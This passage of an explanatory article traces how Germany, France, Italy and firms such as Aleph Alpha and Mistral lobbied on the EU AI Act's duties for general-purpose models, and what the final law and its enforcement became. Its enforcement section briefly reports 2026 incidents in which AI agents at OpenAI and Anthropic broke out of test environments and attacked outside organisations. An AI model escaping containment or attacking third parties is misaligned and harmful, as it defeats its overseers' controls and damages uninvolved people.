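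The American companies also lobbied the member states during the trilogue. In early September, Google wrote to them that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. On 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models. Google wanted the negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models, which the three governments did a month later.

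Corporate Europe Observatory obtained these papers from the Swedish government. They make it hard to trace the German argument to a single company, though they don't prove that anyone in the Economics Ministry acted on them. The Commission also heard mostly from business. Its top officials held 120 meetings on AI regulation in 2023, 93 of them with companies and their associations and 21 with civil society, according to Katzemich and colleagues.

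The American companies and the European start-ups had partly different interests. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, would fall into the strictest tier. A two-tier law would therefore have put its heaviest duties on Aleph Alpha's and Mistral's competitors. But the basic tier would also have bound the start-ups, with documentation and copyright duties like those Andrulis had objected to in May. The joint paper would have spared them both tiers.

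The German AI Association represented both model developers and the far more numerous companies that build on their models. Its statement of 30 November 2023 reflects the tension between the two groups' interests. The association reported its developers' concerns about copyright rules and warned against forcing European companies to reveal trade secrets. It also considered computing power too inflexible a measure for deciding which models needed stricter rules. Yet it supported the spirit of the Commission's compromise on duties towards downstream firms.

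The association, KI Bundesverband, did not want the law to fail. In January 2024, when Germany's approval of the final text was in doubt, it asked whether the law's failure might do more damage than the law itself (KI Bundesverband, 2024). It argued that months of uncertainty could delay AI products in conventional industry.

KIRA, the AI risk centre whose head criticised the joint paper, lobbied in the opposite direction. It states in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens AI Act* (2026) that it pressed for binding transparency and evaluation duties on providers of general-purpose AI.

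### Persuasion or reinforcement?

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Katzemich and colleagues wrote that the two companies had used privileged access to free themselves from regulation in time. Both organisations campaign for tighter control of lobbying, and they have documented contacts more carefully than they have shown what those contacts achieved. For instance, Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the ministry's wish in April to make itself "visible" in AI as a sign of anxiety about American competition, but in the memo the phrase introduces a proposal for a press release about the video conference.

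The timing supports the campaigners. In August 2023 the German government was still reviewing its position on foundation models, and by 9 November it opposed any rules for them. Aleph Alpha's meetings took place both before and after that change. The content of the joint paper also suggests influence. Andrulis had complained about having to document and justify the selection of training data, and the paper's examples for model cards omitted training data. But the American companies' papers, the French government's campaign and the Rome meeting, which other companies also attended, came in the same months.

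Nothing in the ministry's April files or the government's August answer suggests that the ministry favoured binding duties for models, so these documents do not show that Aleph Alpha changed the ministry's mind. The government had supported the Council's rules for general-purpose AI systems, and the joint paper still allowed for rules on systems. On models, the government moved from indecision to opposition. The ministry already feared dependence on American suppliers and had said that rules must not deter development in Europe, so opposing binding duties required little change in its views.

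Officials had also cited Aleph Alpha before the meetings that LobbyControl counted. Their April briefing used the company's €28 million in venture capital to show how far Europe had fallen behind, and named Luminous as a relatively successful German model. Aleph Alpha was useful to the ministry as an example regardless of what its founder told ministers.

Aleph Alpha most likely reinforced a view the Economics Ministry was already leaning towards. It may have had more effect on details, such as documentation, or on other parts of the government, since Scholz and Wissing also met its representatives. Mistral is more likely to have "tipped the scales" in Paris, where a former minister spoke for the company and had influence with the president.

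### What became of the European champions

The argument for sparing European developers rested on the hope that they would become independent rivals to the American companies. Even in 2023, they were not fully independent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had invested in Mistral, and Hewlett Packard had invested in Aleph Alpha.

In February 2024, less than three months after the agreement on the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024) concluded in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap was embarrassing for a company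 that had appealed to European sovereignty, but it does not prove that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

The investment was also small. Mistral raised €600 million in the summer of 2024 at a valuation of almost €6 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 it had raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the Chinese financial portal CFi.CN reported in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Mistral has thus come much closer than Aleph Alpha to what the governments hoped for, even under a law with binding duties for model providers.

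Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the most advanced models in 2024 and turned to software and services, mainly for the public sector. heise online attributes the change to overwhelming American competition. The Act probably did not cause it, because its duties for models did not apply until August 2025. Andrulis had warned, however, that customers would react to the rules before they applied. He had also pointed in 2023 to the enormous gap in capital between his company and OpenAI, and O told the French inquiry in 2026 that money was the first problem for European AI companies.

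Andrulis stepped down as Aleph Alpha's chief executive in October 2025 but remained the largest shareholder, with 28 per cent. In early 2026 the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, agreed to buy Bosch's stake of around 6 per cent, adding to the just under 14 per cent it already held. The new management was planning to cut about 50 jobs.

On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian AI company Cohere signed a merger agreement reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Most of that value presumably lies in Cohere, since Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue was below €1 million, according to CFi.CN. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Schwarz is to invest €500 million, and the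 merger still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it. Aleph Alpha still develops some models, and in October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

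## How much of the proposal survived in the final law?

On 19 November 2023, a day after the three governments circulated their paper, the Commission presented a compromise that became the negotiators' new starting point. It dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished between general-purpose AI models and the general-purpose AI systems built on them, much as the governments had asked. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), every provider would have to document in a model card how its model worked. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first measure by computing power, would face additional monitoring duties. The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice, for instance on how to write a model card. The text did not mention sanctions.

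The Commission had thus combined the joint paper's main instrument, the model card, with the tiers that the governments rejected.

### From deadlock to approval

After the failed meeting of 27 November, the member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate for the Spanish presidency on 1 December, according to Agence Europe. The fifth trilogue opened on 6 December and ended on 8 December with a provisional agreement. The negotiators kept the two tiers and attached binding duties to both.

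Germany's approval remained uncertain for another seven weeks. Wissing dropped his opposition to the deal on 30 January 2024, Table.Media reported, and the Economics and Justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Wissing called the outcome a "workable compromise", according to Computer&Automation's *Germany wants to approve EU law on artificial intelligence*. "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," he said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg (2024), promising to use all the leeway in the Act to avoid double regulation.

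Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that Wissing was isolated within the coalition, and that Berlin's decision tipped the balance against France, which was still resisting. Without Germany, France would have found it much harder to assemble a blocking minority. Member states' ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February.

In the ministry's statement that day (BMWK, 2024), Habeck said the Act would let Europe use the potential of AI "without losing sight of the risks". Justice Minister Marco Buschmann also praised the balance between innovation and protection. The Economics Ministry listed as the first gain that the Act would regulate products but not research and development. It also pointed to the attention paid to small firms and to regulatory sandboxes, a German proposal that gives companies room to test innovations. It said the duties for general-purpose AI models were limited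 and as simple as possible, "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government". It noted the stricter conditions for the most powerful models but didn't mention that Germany had opposed a separate tier.

Some of the pressure to approve the Act came from industry. KI Bundesverband disliked the Act's definition of AI but pointed out that the European elections and the formation of a new Commission would delay any second attempt.

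### Duties for every model

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated version of the text as of July 2026, sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. They must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

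The Commission's non-binding guidelines indicate who counts as a provider. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A firm that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most small firms that fine-tune a model therefore fall outside these rules.

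Lindwald, the fictional developer that withheld its security tests from the maker of a hospital triage tool, would be in a weaker position under the Act than under the joint paper. It would have to tell the toolmaker what kind of data it had used, where the data came from and how it had selected them. It might not have to share the security tests. Lindwald would have to keep its evaluation results on file for the AI Office, but the toolmaker could demand them only if it needed them to understand the model's limits or to comply with the law.

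Lindwald could avoid both documentation duties by releasing the model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and making its parameters and architecture public. It would still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk. According to the Bundestag minutes, Brantner told the digital committee that the German government viewed the exception critically, but did not say why. Firms that build on open-source models can examine the models themselves but gain little from the documentation rules.

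Under Article 56 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the AI Office helps providers and other interested parties draw up codes of practice. A provider can follow an approved code to show that it meets its duties until a European standard is available. If it doesn't follow one, it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The joint paper's codes of conduct would have replaced most binding duties, whereas a provider that ignores a code of practice still has every duty in the Act. Article 101 provides for fines for breaches, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

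### The systemic-risk tier and its threshold

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and misuse.

A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Article 51* contains a presumption based on computation: a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of that number is

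training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two thirds of the threshold. With 405 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Two of the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in 2024 have roughly these parameter and token counts. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, but a 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

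A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. The provider may argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question, but the duties continue to apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used and the number of users. Parsa Marvi of the Social Democrats had suggested the number of users to Brantner as an alternative measure because developers were moving towards smaller models.

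Brantner welcomed this flexibility because she did not want the law to depend permanently on one number. When asked which models were above the threshold in December 2023, she named GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but no model from Aleph Alpha or Mistral.

### Was the result close to Germany's proposal?

The main positions compare as follows.

| | Parliament, 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
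|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | For all foundation models, including a duty to reduce foreseeable risks | A model card for every foundation model | Documentation and copyright duties for all models, risk duties for the most capable |
| Tiers | None in June; two accepted in October | Rejected | Two |
| Model documentation | Information for downstream firms and disclosure of copyrighted training material | Model card, with details left to best practice | Separate documentation for the AI Office and downstream firms, plus a public training summary |
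| Codes | Acceptable in November alongside binding duties | Codes of conduct instead of further duties | Codes of practice as a way to show compliance |
| Sanctions | From the start | None at first, possible after repeated breaches | Fines, enforceable from August 2026 |

Brantner told the digital committee on 13 December that the result on foundation models was "very close" to what Germany had proposed. She said the government had never wanted to exclude the models from the regulation entirely. It had wanted providers of smaller models to implement the rules through codes of practice, she said, and the negotiators had adopted that part.

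Brantner was describing the December compromise as if it had been the German position in November. She was right that the joint paper did not leave models entirely unregulated, since it required a model card. But the governments had proposed codes for all foundation models, not just smaller ones, and had rejected tiers.

Brantner also told Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU that models without systemic risk faced only transparency duties, at first through codes of practice and later through standards, and that this was "exactly the proposal" Germany had made. The duties are mostly about transparency, but they are binding and include a copyright policy, and the Commission can enforce them with fines without waiting for repeated breaches. Brantner had not yet seen the complete text, which excuses some imprecision about the details but not about the tiers.

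The opposition thought Germany had achieved much less. Reinhard Brandl said that large parts of the paper were evidently missing from the result, and he was right about its central demands. Jarzombek called the deal the "worst of both worlds" because it allowed some biometric surveillance and imposed excessive bureaucracy on foundation models.

Brantner replied that one had to compare the result with Parliament's and the Council's original positions, and that the paper had made a very noticeable difference. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry said the initiative had led to lighter regulation of models than Parliament had planned. For example, Parliament's June position made every provider responsible for reducing foreseeable risks, but the Act has no such duty below the systemic-risk tier.

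This comparison overstates the joint paper's influence, because Parliament had already accepted two tiers on 24 October. The basic duties in the Spanish draft of 5 November were already close to those in Article 53. The larger changes between that draft and the Act were in the upper tier, where notification and the provider's own evaluations replaced public database registration and audits. These changes mainly helped the American companies expected to fall into that tier. The governments may also have discouraged Parliament from asking for more in December, but the successive drafts cannot show that.

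Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the campaign groups that investigated the lobbying, saw the outcome as largely a success for Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The companies avoided the stricter tier, at least in 2023, but the October compromise would also have spared them most of that tier's obligations. Under the basic tier, they must still supply the documentation and training summary that Jonas Andrulis had objected to in May 2023.

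Germany got some of what it wanted. The Act distinguishes models from systems, builds on documentation, lets industry help write the codes and gives standards bodies a role. It also gave providers a year without fines, since their duties applied from 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. That year resembles the observation period in the joint paper, except that it ended on a fixed date. "Very close" still overstates the match, because the governments did not achieve their main aim of keeping binding duties on models to a minimum.

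### The code and its signatories

Independent experts completed the first code of practice in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers, while its safety and security chapter concerns only those with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Aleph Alpha and Mistral signed the whole code, but Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

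In *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha said it had helped shape the code at the AI Office's invitation. It praised the code's transparency towards downstream firms and the way obligations scale with a provider's size. "Progress does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them," it wrote. Two years earlier, Andrulis had doubted that a company of Aleph Alpha's size could cope with such rules. The Act's duties for smaller providers are much lighter than those he was criticising, so the company had not simply reversed its view. But it now described the code as a source of legal certainty and cited its own model cards and detailed documentation as evidence of good practice.

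### More models above the line

The threshold soon became outdated. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Habeck had left office by then, but the aim of protecting European developers remained. The request suggests that some of these firms expected to reach the upper tier. Yoshua Bengio, who had opposed the joint paper, also supported revising the threshold.

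The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, although tens of models were expected to pass the existing one within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated text of July 2026 retains 10^25. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters exceeds it on the estimate above, and the newest flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost certainly do too. The tier, which covered two well-known model families in December 2023, has therefore become much broader without any change in the law.

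### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that downstream firms can file a complaint if a provider's documentation falls short. If Lindwald refused to cooperate, the maker of the triage tool could therefore complain to an authority able to do more than publish the complaint.

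The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer in which AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

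It is doubtful whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the companies might nonetheless have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

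Of its gains, the Economics Ministry had put the research exemption first. At a meeting in December 2023, Brantner called it "extremely important", saying that regulating research would have hindered innovation. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked how anyone could separate free research from regulated applications when large technology companies did most of the research. Brantner answered that definitions and case law would settle this, as they do in other fields. The exemption could now decide whether the Commission's first major case against model providers succeeds.

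### Models first, applications later

The three governments had wanted the law to regulate applications first and add binding rules on models later, if they proved necessary. As adopted, the Act reversed that order. The model duties applied twelve months after it entered into force, and most other rules were due to apply after twenty-four. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, widened the gap by postponing the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The rules on general-purpose AI models continue to apply. For at least sixteen months, the Commission can therefore fine Lindwald for inadequate documentation while the maker of the triage tool does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.
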